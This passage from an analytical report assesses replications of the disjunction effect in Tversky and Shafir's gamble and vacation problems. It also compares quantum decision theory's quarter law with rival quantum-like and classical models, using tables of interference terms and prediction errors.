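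But a smaller effect would not be evidence of decoherence in particular. People who do not know whether the first bet was won cannot tell each other, so their conversation is not like a record of which slit a particle went through. Ordinary persuasion would also reduce the fallacy in groups. If 60% of individuals make the error, and anyone who sees it can convince the others, only 0.6³, or 22%, of groups of three will make it. Discussing the gamble would probably also lead players to work out what they would do after a win and after a loss, which was enough to restore the sure-thing principle in Tversky and Shafir's study.

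## What have repetitions of the experiments found?

In most repetitions of the gamble, the disjunction effect was smaller than in 1992. In the largest one, some people gambled more, not less, when they did not know the first result. The vacation finding has replicated better.

*Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* (Surov, Pilkevich and colleagues, 2019) collects eleven sets of acceptance rates for the gamble. Three come from Tversky and Shafir at Stanford, four from Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) at Salzburg, three from Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) at Wichita State, and one from the paper's own experiment in St Petersburg. The last column below is an independent calculation of the interference term for accepting, which is the unknown-outcome rate minus the average of the other two rates.

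| Data set | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, separate groups | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| Stanford, same people, days apart | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Stanford, all questions together | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.84 | +0.205 |
| Salzburg, original stakes | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.065 |
| Salzburg, small stakes | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.145 |
| Salzburg, small stakes, all questions together | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.155 |
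| Salzburg, small stakes, real money | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Wichita, coin | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.175 |
| Wichita, weighted dice | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.29 to −0.14 |
| Wichita, weighted dice, other bets | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.60 | −0.13 to +0.11 |
| St Petersburg | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

Surov and colleagues print 0.35 for the unknown rate in the second row, which would make the term −0.29. The value of 0.36 comes from the individual answers.

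In the two experiments with weighted dice, winning and losing were not equally likely. The classical average therefore lies closer to one of the known rates, so the table gives the range of values possible across all odds. Treating the odds as equal would give −0.215 and −0.01. The average is −0.12 whether it includes those two values, for eleven terms in total, or only the other nine.

Sample sizes are available for six of the sets: 71 people in each of the separate Stanford groups, 98 and 87 in the other two Stanford experiments, 35 in the Salzburg experiment with all questions together, 55 in the Wichita coin experiment and 85 in St Petersburg. Weighting these six sets by the number of people who answered the unknown version again gives a mean of −0.12.

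The results at Stanford differ from those elsewhere, which the average doesn't show. The six equal-odds experiments outside Stanford all have negative terms. These average −0.13, about half the size of the two standard Stanford results. Counting those with weighted dice, there were eight experiments outside Stanford, and in four of them the unknown rate was lower than both known rates. None of the eight had the reversed majority that Yukalov and Sornette's stricter definition requires, and only the 1992 data in the table have it.

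### Small stakes, real money and questions asked together

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner first repeated the gamble with separate groups and the original stakes, converted into Austrian schillings. They then cut the stakes to a tenth, had the same people answer every version at the smaller stakes, and finally used real money. None of the four experiments showed a significant disjunction effect.

In the last experiment, Broekaert and colleagues led students to believe that they were risking their own money and cancelled the debts only at the end. They point out that people who agree to such a study may be unusually willing to take risks. They report that real money made no difference to behaviour. The interference term was similar with and without it, but acceptance after a loss was 0.32 with real money and 0.70 when separate groups imagined the same small stakes.

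The effect may have been present even though no result was significant. All four interference terms were negative, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if positive and negative terms were equally likely. But two of the four acceptance rates for people who didn't know the first bet's outcome lie between the rates for a win and a loss, so interference isn't needed to explain them if people were pessimistic about that bet. In the real-money experiment, the classical average matches the observed rate of 0.38 if people believed they had a 17% chance of having won. This belief would be mistaken, since the coin was fair, but it would not violate the law of total probability.

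The only positive term in the table comes from 87 people who saw all three questions on the same page, with the unknown outcome last. Acceptance without knowing the result rose to 84%, higher than after a known win or a known loss. Tversky and Shafir argued that people noticed they had accepted in both known cases and therefore accepted in the third. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 56% accepted after a loss, so at least 28% of the group must have refused in that case and then accepted without knowing the result.

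Presenting the questions together does not reliably reverse the effect, either. The Salzburg experiment that presented them together has a term of −0.155. Surov and colleagues exclude both of these sets from their main analysis because of the presentation, but keep the Wichita coin experiment, which they describe as a repetition of the version with separate groups. Broekaert and colleagues, however, list individual answers to all three questions for the Wichita experiment and say its questions also appeared together, in random order. That experiment has a term of −0.175.

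### The order of the questions

Broekaert and colleagues ran the largest test of the gamble, an online study. They suspected that the size of the stakes, the order of the questions or people's attitudes to risk might explain the earlier disagreements. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each a flat $0.90. The bets were imaginary and came in five sizes, from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a hidden attention check, which required pressing a specified button.

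In Broekaert and colleagues' first experiment, one group of 118 people saw only bets with a known first result, and another of 114 saw only bets with an unknown one. A third group of 94 saw all three kinds of bet (first result won, lost or unknown) in random order, and showed no disjunction effect at any stake. The first two groups differed notably only at the lowest stake, where 68% accepted after a win, 71% after a loss and 87% without knowing the result, the opposite of a disjunction effect. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing five stakes.

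In their second experiment, Broekaert and colleagues controlled the order of the bets. Of 1,119 people with complete records, 822 passed both attention checks. Of these, 407 answered a block of bets with known first results before a block with unknown ones, and 415 answered the unknown block first. Each person considered fifteen second bets (five after a win, five after a loss and five after an unknown result) and ten single bets with no earlier game. To make the unknown case mean exactly "won or lost", Broekaert and colleagues told people that the coin had been tossed but that they would not learn the result until they had made their next decision.

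The people who met the unknown bets first gambled more under uncertainty, across the whole range of stakes. The increase over their acceptance rate after a loss, the higher of the two known rates, was highly significant (p = 0.000006). For those who saw the known results first, the unknown rate stayed between the two known rates, as the law of total probability would lead one to expect. At the original stakes of $200 and $100, the published patterns of answers give these rates, with independently calculated interference terms and standard errors:

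| Group | People | Win | Loss | Unknown | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed | 94 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Known results first | 407 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 | +0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Unknown results first | 415 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.09 ± 0.02 |

The group that saw the known results first is the closest match to the 98 people in the 1992 experiment, who were also asked about the unknown outcome last. The group's interference term is close to zero, and its difference from the 1992 value of −0.28 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

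The increase came mainly from the 429 more cautious people, who had turned down at least one of the ten single bets. The missing information made them gamble less or more depending on the order of the blocks (p = 0.000003). Winning or losing made hardly any difference to how often they gambled.

The other 393 people, who had accepted all ten single bets, gambled much more after a loss than after a win, but showed no disjunction effect in either order. Their gambling rate rose slightly when they met the unknown bets first, though not significantly. They were not simply clicking the same button, since its position changed at random and they took slightly longer over the task than the cautious group, 652 seconds on average against 621. Accepting every bet also made sense, because each had a positive expected value.

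Broekaert and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who begin with known results have already imagined losing, and that cautious people may carry more of that loss into the unknown bets. People who begin with unknown results have only read that a game took place. This could explain why people gamble more in one order than in the other, but not why they gamble more when the result is unknown than after either a win or a loss. The increase also conflicts with Tversky and Shafir's account of the 87 people who gambled more under uncertainty, because it occurred before anyone had considered the known cases.

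The experiment raises a problem for Tversky and Shafir's explanation of the original effect, too. They had given it a mathematical form using prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and losses count for more than equal gains. A person who knows the first result adds it to the possible results of the second bet. A person who does not know it judges the second bet as if starting from zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of x dollars is worth √x and a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x:

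| First result | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | ½√400 + ½√100 = 15.0 | √200 = 14.1 | accept |
| Lost $100 | ½√100 − √200 = −9.1 | −2√100 = −20.0 | accept |
| Unknown | ½√200 − √100 = −2.9 | 0 | refuse |

This rival of QDT produces the reversal without any interference. Quadrupling the stakes doubles every value in the table, which should make people more willing to accept after a known result, but Broekaert and colleagues found that people gambled less as the stakes rose. The account also gives no reason for the order of the questions to matter, so the repetitions count against it as well as against QDT.

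The online study might have weakened the effect by having people make many similar choices within about ten minutes. In their 1992 experiments, Tversky and Shafir left days between the questions for the same 98 people, which made it harder to recall earlier answers. But the 1992 effect was almost as large in separate groups, who had no earlier answers to recall, and Broekaert and colleagues did not find it when they compared separate groups either.

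### Do only individual answers count?

Lambdin and Burdsal argued that researchers had been analysing the wrong data. The sure-thing principle concerns what one person would do in three situations, so they held that an experiment can test it only if the same people answer all three versions. They also proposed looking only at people who accept after a win and after a loss, and counting how many of them refuse when the result is unknown. They suggested that the Salzburg results might be significant after all if analysed this way.

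The argument goes slightly too far, because averages from separate groups can sometimes prove a breach. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a lower limit on the unknown rate and an upper limit equal to the sum of the two known rates. An unknown rate outside either limit would prove a breach. All eleven data sets in the first table stay within both limits, so the averages from these experiments do leave the question open.

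Broekaert and colleagues object to the proposed selection of people because it treats each answer as a settled preference. Imagine a population in which everyone has a 60% chance of accepting any bet, whatever they know about the first result. By chance, 36% will accept both after a win and after a loss, and 40% of those will then refuse when the result is unknown. Lambdin and Burdsal would count these refusals as breaches of the principle, although uncertainty affects no one in this population.

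A fairer test compares the number of breaches observed with the number expected if the answers were independent. The table below includes everyone who made the same choice after a win and after a loss. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the answer patterns that Broekaert and colleagues list.

| Data set | Broke the principle | Expected if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|
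| Stanford, 98 people | 58% | 58% |
| Salzburg, 35 people | 20% | 53% |
| Wichita, 55 people | 28% | 53% |
| Online, all kinds mixed | 24% | 48% |
| Online, known results first | 20% | 39% |
| Online, unknown results first | 25% | 41% |

In every repetition, people broke the principle far less often than at Stanford, and at most about half as often as they would have if their answers were independent. Most people to whom the principle applied obeyed it. Some of this consistency may arise because people answer all the questions in one sitting, so they can remember their earlier choices and try to match them. The remaining breaches could come from uncertainty or from ordinary inconsistency. Asking the same known-outcome question twice would help separate these two causes by showing how often people change their answers when their information stays the same.

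Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence in their own data that people systematically broke the sure-thing principle. The pattern accept, accept, refuse, which was the most common in 1992, did not contribute significantly to the small disjunction effect among cautious people. That effect came from a slight surplus of all three patterns in which people accept in at least one known case and refuse in the unknown one.

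### The vacation problem repeats better than the gamble

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, tested both of the 1992 problems on 890 Mechanical Turk workers. They randomly assigned people to answer either one version of a problem or all versions, so they could compare the two designs directly.

Cramér's V measures how strongly choices depend on the version of the question, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the repetition, V for the vacation problem was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.37. It was 0.22 in the original data from *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, so the repetition found at least as strong an effect. For the gamble, V fell from 0.26 in the original to 0.11, with an interval that includes zero.

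Cramér's V does not distinguish a disjunction effect from a simple difference between winners and losers, but it does limit the size of the interference. With two possible answers and three groups of equal size:

V² = [½(W − L)² + ⅔q²] / [3m(1 − m)]

Here W and L are the acceptance rates after a win and after a loss, and m is the average of all three rates. The separate Stanford groups have W = 0.69, L = 0.57 and q = −0.25, which gives the published V of 0.26. If Ziano and colleagues made the same comparison with groups of equal size, a V of 0.11 means that q was between about −0.12 and 0.12. It would reach either limit only if people accepted equally often after a win and after a loss.

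The vacation result is therefore the more dependable of the two. But because participants could pay $5 to postpone their decision, a successful repetition confirms only that people will pay to wait for information. It doesn't confirm that they break the sure-thing principle or that two possible outcomes interfere.

The effect in the gamble and the vacation problem may also depend on how the questions are worded. *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bagassi and Macchi, 2006) examines how readers would interpret the questions and then rewords them. It concludes that the effect comes from irrelevant goals that the text introduces, not from uncertainty about the outcome. If this is right, rewording a question could remove the effect while leaving the person just as uncertain. QDT attributes the effect to that uncertainty, so it would need to explain why the interference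 disappears when the wording changes.

### How one quarter compares with the repetitions

The quarter law predicts too little gambling in all six of the equal-odds experiments outside Stanford that Surov and colleagues list:

| Data set | Classical average, f | Quarter law, f − 0.25 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg, original stakes | 0.535 | 0.285 | 0.47 |
| Salzburg, small stakes | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.62 |
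| Salzburg, small stakes, all questions together | 0.585 | 0.335 | 0.43 |
| Salzburg, small stakes, real money | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Wichita, coin | 0.555 | 0.305 | 0.38 |
| St Petersburg | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The quarter law's predictions are off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.13 for the classical average, which assumes no interference. The observed rates lie about halfway between the two predictions, so the quarter law is barely more accurate here than the rule it was meant to correct.

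The St Petersburg experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the law. Surov and colleagues gave each of 85 students at a technical school a booklet of seven questions, drawn from the three versions in random order, and told them to choose the first answer that came to mind. Most refused to play again, whatever they knew about the first game. Subtracting 25 percentage points from such a low acceptance rate predicts that hardly anyone would accept in the unknown version, but 17% of the answers to it accepted.

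Each repetition is a weak test on its own because its sample is small. The interference term is −0.16 ± 0.08 for the 35 people in Salzburg and −0.17 ± 0.07 for the 55 in Wichita, and neither result rules out the predicted −0.25. For St Petersburg it is about −0.10 ± 0.05, if the sample counts as 85 answers to each version. Combining the three, with more weight for the more precise ones, gives −0.14 ± 0.04, which is at least three standard errors from both zero and −0.25. Taken alone, these student experiments suggest a real effect of about half the predicted size.

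Broekaert and colleagues tested three groups online at the original stakes. Adding these groups to the six earlier data sets of known size, and weighting all nine by the number of people, brings the average interference term to about −0.01. This is a poor estimate of any single underlying effect, because the two largest groups supply more than half of the people and the results vary too much for sampling error to explain. But it shows that the support for −0.25 depends heavily on which experiments one counts.

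Later work on QDT presents the evidence as more settled than this. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* calls violations of the sure-thing principle "typical" of two-step games, and *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* reports good agreement with the 1992 results without fitted parameters. *Role of collective information in networks of quantum operating agents* (2022) describes the disjunction effect as "confirmed in numerous studies", but adds that many observations also show the effect weakening. QDT explains this weakening as the result of people exchanging information, which can't account for the online results because those participants answered alone.

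The quarter law is a claim about the average size of the interference term, and in the repetitions with equal odds that average is half the predicted size or less. Yukalov and Sornette can reply that one quarter is only a typical value, and that interference depends on the context because strategic states do. This makes a single small or positive term compatible with the theory, but not the low average.

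For context to explain more of the results, the theory would need a rule that predicts when uncertainty discourages people and by how much. The 415 people who answered the unknown questions first gambled more. This counts against one natural candidate, that the full effect appears only when people consider the unknown outcome before working out what they would do after a win or a loss. Reversing the sign of the estimate for this group would not make it fit either, because their interference term at the original stakes was +0.09, not +0.25.

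## How do other quantum-like models account for the same choices?

Every quantum-like model of the gamble needs a number that determines how winning and losing combine when the result is unknown, and this number cannot be derived from the choices of people who know the result. QDT sets the size of the effect at one quarter and takes its direction from uncertainty aversion. Most rival models let the effect differ between experiments. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, describe the usual method of deducing the phase angle from the three observed rates, including the rate the model is meant to explain. A few researchers instead calculate the angle from a rule, so their predictions can be compared directly with the quarter law.

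### Beliefs that change during the choice

In 2006 Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend proposed a model in which the state of mind changes while a person deliberates. Busemeyer and Pothos applied this dynamic model to the prisoner's dilemma and the gamble in 2009, and Broekaert and colleagues later extended it to cover the order of the questions. The state has the same four components as in QDT: accepting or refusing, combined with a win or a loss. It starts from what the person has been told and then follows the Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change over time:

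ψ(t) = e^(−iHt) ψ(0)

H is a matrix called the Hamiltonian, which controls the change. In the version by Broekaert and colleagues, its entries are:

| | AX₁ | BX₁ | AX₂ | BX₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX₁ (accept, won) | 1 | δ₁ | 0 | γ |
| BX₁ (refuse, won) | δ₁ | −1 | γ | 0 |
| AX₂ (accept, lost) | 0 | γ | 1 | δ₂ |
| BX₂ (refuse, lost) | γ | 0 | δ₂ | −1 |

The parameters δ₁ and δ₂ describe how attractive the second bet is after a win and after a loss. The parameter γ couples beliefs to actions by linking "accept, having won" to "refuse, having lost", and "refuse, having won" to "accept, having lost", so a switch of belief goes together with a switch of choice. In the 2009 version, the corresponding parameter represented cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's actions. Deliberation stops at t = π/2 by convention, which, according to Moreira and Wichert,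 the earlier work equated with about two seconds.

The probability of accepting is then |ψ(AX₁)|² + |ψ(AX₂)|². This is the ordinary measurement that shows no interference in QDT. The probabilities of accepting and refusing add up to 1 for every state, so the dynamic model avoids QDT's problem with totals. Its interference happens earlier, during deliberation.

A simplified case, which Broekaert and colleagues do not work out, shows how. Let the bet be equally attractive after a win and a loss (δ₁ = δ₂ = δ), and let everyone start undecided and fully believe what they are told. For a number k, define:

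r(k) = ½ + [k / (1 + k²)] · sin²(½π√(1 + k²))

Solving the equation gives these acceptance rates:

- result known: ½ [r(δ + γ) + r(δ − γ)]
- result unknown: r(δ + γ)

The two values of r belong to the directions "win plus loss" and "win minus loss". Someone who knows the result starts with equal parts of both directions, while someone who does not know starts entirely in "win plus loss". Without coupling, both directions lead to the same acceptance rate and the effect disappears. With coupling, they lead to different rates:

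| Case | δ | γ | Result known | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 0.26 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Matches the 1992 gamble | 0.26 | −0.40 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Same, with the sign of γ reversed | 0.26 | +0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Two fitted numbers reproduce the classical average and the unknown-outcome rate for the 98 people in the gamble. But reversing the sign of γ turns the disjunction effect into an equally large increase in gambling. The equation allows either sign, so the sign has to come from the data.

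The coupling also means, oddly, that someone who has just heard that they won can end the deliberation in one of the "lost" states. The probability of this is 14% in the second row of the table. Broekaert and colleagues accept some mixing of this kind and attribute it to the surrounding questions, which include bets with the opposite result.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Widdows and colleagues quote average defection rates of 0.82 when the other player has defected, 0.72 when the other has cooperated, and 0.64 when the other's move is unknown. With δ = 0.34 and γ = −0.20, the simplified model matches both the unknown rate and the average of the two known rates. Here δ favours defecting. The model cannot match the 37% cooperation in Shafir and Tversky's original experiment. If the unknown state is a combination of the two known states, and all three evolve under the same Hamiltonian, the probability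 of a choice in the unknown case cannot exceed the sum of its rates in the two known cases. This limits cooperation to 19%, as does QDT's formula for two intentions with two forms each. The dynamic model can exceed that limit only if one of its assumptions changes, for example by assuming that people only half-believe what they are told about the other player.

### Nine parameters and thirty acceptance rates

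Broekaert and colleagues added that kind of partial belief when they fitted the model to their online experiment. Their quantum model has nine parameters:

- four for the attractiveness of the bet, which changes with the stake and differs between a win and a loss
- one for how sensitive people are to that attractiveness
- one for the coupling γ
- two for how fully people believe a stated result, one for each block of questions
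- one, κ, for what people carry over from the known results to the unknown ones

The last parameter, κ, allows the effect to depend on the order of the questions. People who see the unknown bets first start with an angle of 0° between winning and losing, as in the simplified case. People who have already answered the known bets start with an angle of κ × 180°. In the simplified case, their interference term is the first group's term multiplied by the cosine of this angle, so 90° removes the effect and 180° reverses it. The model can therefore produce more gambling in one order and less in the other, which a fixed interference term of −0.25 cannot do.

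For comparison, Broekaert and colleagues built two classical models with nine parameters each. One is a Markov model, in which ordinary probabilities flow between the same four states. The other is a logistic model, which converts a weighted average of the bet's attractiveness after a win and after a loss into a probability. They fitted each model to 30 acceptance rates (three kinds of bet, five stakes and two orders), separately for the more and less cautious participants. They measured the lack of fit with a statistic called G, which is zero for a perfect fit:

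| Participants | Logistic | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 61.0 | 52.8 | 24.2 |
| Less cautious | 62.2 | 68.1 | 22.9 |
| Both | 123.2 | 120.9 | 47.0 |

With 30 rates and nine parameters, a correct model should have a G of about 21 for each group and should exceed 33 only one time in twenty. The quantum model passes this test in both groups, and the classical models fail it in both. The test is approximate because it treats the rates as independent, although each person contributed to 15 of them. The difference between the models is still large, and penalizing extra parameters doesn't change the ranking because all three models have the same number.

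The two classical models could not have produced a disjunction effect with any parameter values. In the Markov model, the starting probabilities for an unknown result are an average of those for a win and a loss, and the same transition probabilities apply in all three cases, so the final probability is also an average. The logistic model instead averages the attractiveness of the bet, which also keeps the predicted rate of betting after an unknown result between the rates after a win and a loss. The poor fits are therefore evidence against averaging, but not against classical probability in general. The comparison did not include a classical model in which missing information changes how people evaluate the bet, although Broekaert and colleagues mention that extra noise between a state and a decision might let a Markov model break the averaging rule.

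Interference may not be the main reason the quantum model fits better, either. The quantum model leads the Markov model by 45 points among the less cautious participants, who showed no significant disjunction effect in either order, and by 29 points among the more cautious ones, who produced the order effect. Its lead over the logistic model is also larger in the less cautious group. Some of the advantage must come from other features of the quantum model, such as how its rates respond to the stakes. Dividing the participants more finely gives more support to interference, because the quantum model did best in the two subgroups that contributed most to the departures from the law of total probability.

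The dynamic model describes the online results far better than the quarter law does, but it predicts less. Broekaert and colleagues evaluated it on the same rates they had used to fit it. The quarter law has no fitted parameters, and it predicted the size and direction of the shift from the classical average before anyone ran the experiment. That prediction failed at the original stakes, where the interference terms were close to zero or positive.

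### "Won or lost" as a new concept

Diederik Aerts, Sandro Sozzo and colleagues start from the psychology of concepts. When people combine two concepts, their judgements do not always follow the logic of "and" and "or". Pisano and Sozzo (2020) review examples from the psychologist James Hampton in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. People gave an ashtray a membership score of 0.70 as a home furnishing and 0.30 as furniture, but only 0.25 as "home furnishing or furniture". An olive scored 0.50 as a fruit, 0.10 as a vegetable and 0.80 as "fruits or vegetables". Aerts and Sozzo's group concludes that people sometimes judge the combination as a new concept in its own right.

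On this account, "I won or I lost" is also a new concept, and people who do not know the result respond to it as a whole. A vector |W⟩ stands for having won and a perpendicular vector |L⟩ for having lost. The combination is (|W⟩ + |L⟩)/√2. If M is the projector for playing again, the probability of playing is:

p(unknown) = ½ [p(win) + p(loss)] + Re⟨W|M|L⟩

The last term is the interference. Unlike in QDT, M does not preserve the labels "won" and "lost", so this term remains under an ordinary measurement. The probabilities of playing and refusing also add up to 1 automatically.

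Pisano and Sozzo then build the vectors explicitly in three dimensions. When the two known rates add up to more than 1, as they do in the gamble, the interference term becomes:

√{[1 − p(win)] · [1 − p(loss)]} · cos θ

For the 98 people in the 1992 experiment, the square root is 0.357 and the interference term is −0.28, which requires an angle of 141.76°. QDT has the same calculation under another name. Its angle for refusing is 38.24°, exactly 180° minus 141.76°, because the interference terms for playing and refusing have opposite signs. The two theories differ in what combines, but the three rates provide the same information in both.

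Researchers choose the angle, which determines the sign of the interference, after seeing the result. The model needs destructive interference for the ashtray and constructive interference for the olive, so the idea of a new concept does not imply either direction. Pisano and Sozzo treat uncertainty aversion as one of several contexts that may influence the outcome. They concede that quantum models of cognition do not yet have "systematic and substantial predictive power", which they attribute to a shortage of data.

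This account cannot produce every result, because the interference term cannot be larger than the square root in the formula. In Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma, that limit is about 0.07, but the observed shift was 0.275. Pisano and Sozzo note that other problematic combinations of concepts need a larger mathematical space, and this experiment would need one too.

### Calculating the angle from the known answers

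Moreira and Wichert wanted a model that predicts choices. They regard the quarter law as the only earlier quantum-like proposal that does, but object that it gives the same interference term for every problem. They propose a quantum-like Bayesian network instead. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of which events influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each event. Moreira and Wichert replace the probabilities with amplitudes, let the routes to each choice interfere, and divide the results for the two choices by their sum so that they add up to 1.

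They calculate the phase angle from the known-outcome answers by a similarity rule. One vector, a, contains the joint probabilities of accepting with a win and with a loss. Another, b, contains those of refusing. Together with their difference, the vectors form a triangle with angle C between a and b, angle A opposite a, and angle B opposite b. The rule then uses the ratio s = (C − B)/A:

- if s is below 0, the phase is 180°
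- if s is above 0.2, the phase is 180° − C/2
- otherwise, the phase is 180° − C

Moreira and Wichert chose the thresholds by looking at experiments on the gamble and the prisoner's dilemma. They then tested the rule on experiments of the same kind, including ones they had already used, so a good fit would partly result from how they chose the thresholds.

For the 1992 gamble, using the average of the two designs, the rule gives 180°. The two routes to each choice then almost cancel, leaving 0.0024 for accepting and 0.0042 for refusing. Dividing 0.0024 by the sum gives an acceptance rate of 0.36, against an observed 0.37. The prediction matches because, at 180°, the network approximately swaps the probabilities of accepting and refusing if the known rates are similar. The average acceptance rate was 0.635, so the prediction is close to 0.365.

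Because the final rate depends on such small remainders, it is very sensitive to the angle. In one of the prisoner's dilemma games, an error of less than two degrees changed the predicted rate by 0.07. The prediction also depends on which of the two answers the rule is applied to, a problem that Moreira and Wichert do not discuss. In their worked example, which uses averages from several prisoner's dilemma studies, the observed defection rate was 0.64. Applying the rule to defection gives a predicted defection rate of 0.72. Applying it to cooperation swaps a and b, makes s negative and sets the phase to 180°, which lowers the predicted defection rate to 0.19.

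Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020), in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, replaced both the division and the learned thresholds. Their "law of balance" requires the interference terms for the two choices to cancel, which is Yukalov and Sornette's interference alternation. Each choice then has a range of possible probabilities, from its utility factor minus the largest allowed interference to its utility factor plus that amount. A "law of maximum uncertainty" picks a value:

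- If the ranges for the two choices do not overlap, the prediction is the pair of values closest to one half.
- If they overlap, the less common choice takes over roughly the probability of the more common one, and vice versa.

The name fits only the first case. In the second, one half would be the most uncertain prediction, but Wichert and colleagues reject it because it would discard what is known about the choices. The predicted refusal rate jumps when the rule changes. If 24% of people refuse after a win and 24% after a loss, the model predicts that 48% will refuse when the result is unknown. If 26% refuse in each known case, the prediction is 74%.

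Both papers compare their predictions with a fixed interference term of 0.25. They use prisoner's dilemma results from Shafir and Tversky, Li and Taplin, Busemeyer and colleagues, and Hristova and Grinberg, and averages of the gamble results from Stanford, Salzburg and Wichita. The first four rows below give defection rates, and the last three give gambling rates. The classical column and the average errors are independent calculations.

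| Experiment | Observed | Classical average | Quarter law | Similarity rule | Maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Li and Taplin | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stanford | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
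| Salzburg | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wichita | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Average error | | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Moreira and Wichert report an average error of 6.3% of the observed rate for their rule and 16.5% for the quarter law. The 6.3% includes a prediction of 0.41 for Wichita, but their analysis shows that no angle can give less than 0.46 there. With 0.46, the error rises to 8.0%, still about half that of the quarter law. The balanced version, which does not use learned thresholds, has almost no advantage over the quarter law.

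The table also shows how the ceiling on interference limits the balanced version. For Shafir and Tversky's experiment, that version allows defection rates only from 0.84 to 0.97, so no angle can produce the observed 0.63. The quarter law and the similarity rule come close because neither imposes the ceiling. The quarter law adds 0.25 whatever the joint probabilities are, and the similarity rule rescales two numbers that have nearly cancelled.

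Li and Taplin's result is an average of seven games. Moreira and Wichert also predicted each game separately, with average errors of 6.4% for their rule and 24.2% for the quarter law. They did not score the classical average, which assumes no interference and has an error of about 11%. In these games, it therefore predicts better than the quarter law, which assumes a fixed amount of interference.

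### A nearly constant angle

Surov and colleagues calculated the phase for accepting the gamble in the ten earlier experiments, then excluded the two that presented all questions together and the two that used weighted dice. In the remaining six, the phase ranged from 97° to 117°, with an average of 107° and a standard deviation of 7°. They proposed that the phase in this gamble is nearly constant across countries, languages and cultures.

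The interference term can vary even when the angle is constant, because it also depends on the joint probabilities and shrinks when few people accept. This gave the constant-angle hypothesis an advantage in St Petersburg, where acceptance was low in every condition. With an angle of 107° ± 7°, the hypothesis predicts that 19% ± 3% will accept without knowing the result. The observed figure was 17%, and the quarter law predicts 2%. This counts as a real prediction because Surov and colleagues had estimated the angle from other people's experiments, though the classical average of 27% was also not far off.

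They put the odds of six random angles falling within 20° of one another at less than 1 in 500,000. That figure is right only if the 20° window was chosen before seeing the data, and the odds for a window chosen afterwards are about 1 in 11,000. Random angles are also a poor comparison, because an experiment with no interference has an angle of 90° and one with weak negative interference has an angle slightly above it. Experiments with modest effects will therefore cluster near 90°, whatever the cause of the effects. Angles within the cluster can also correspond to effects of quite different sizes. With the acceptance rates of the 1992 gamble, an angle of 100° corresponds to an interference term of −0.11, and 114° to −0.26. Including the four omitted experiments doubles the standard deviation to 14°.

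The regularity also appears only in the angles for accepting. In the same six experiments, the angles for refusing range from below 40° to above 80° and average about 60°. Using that average for St Petersburg would give a refusal rate of 109%. It is unclear why the phase would be stable for only one answer if it encoded a stable relation in people's minds between winning and losing, as Surov and colleagues suggest.

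### The models on data they had not used

The proposals differ in what they take from the data and in what decides whether uncertainty lowers or raises the acceptance rate:

| Model | Fitted to data | Predicted from the known-outcome rates | What fixes the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter law | nothing | a rate | uncertainty aversion |
| Dynamic model | attractiveness, coupling and, in the 2020 version, belief and carry-over | limits only | the fitted coupling and carry-over angle |
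| Combined concept | one angle per experiment | limits only | the fitted angle |
| Similarity rule | two thresholds, from earlier experiments | a rate | which choice's routes cancel more completely |
| Maximum uncertainty | nothing | a rate | always a shift towards the less common choice |
| Constant angle | one angle, from six experiments | a rate | the earlier experiments |

Only the quarter law takes its sign from a claim about what people feel. That makes it easier to test, and easier to refute.

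The four rules that predict a rate can be applied to results that played no part in designing them: those from St Petersburg and the two online groups who saw the questions in blocks, at the original stakes. Apart from Surov and colleagues' own prediction, the following are independent calculations:

| | St Petersburg | Online, known results first | Online, unknown results first |
|---|---|---|---|
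| Classical average | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Quarter law | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Similarity rule | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Constant angle | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Observed | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

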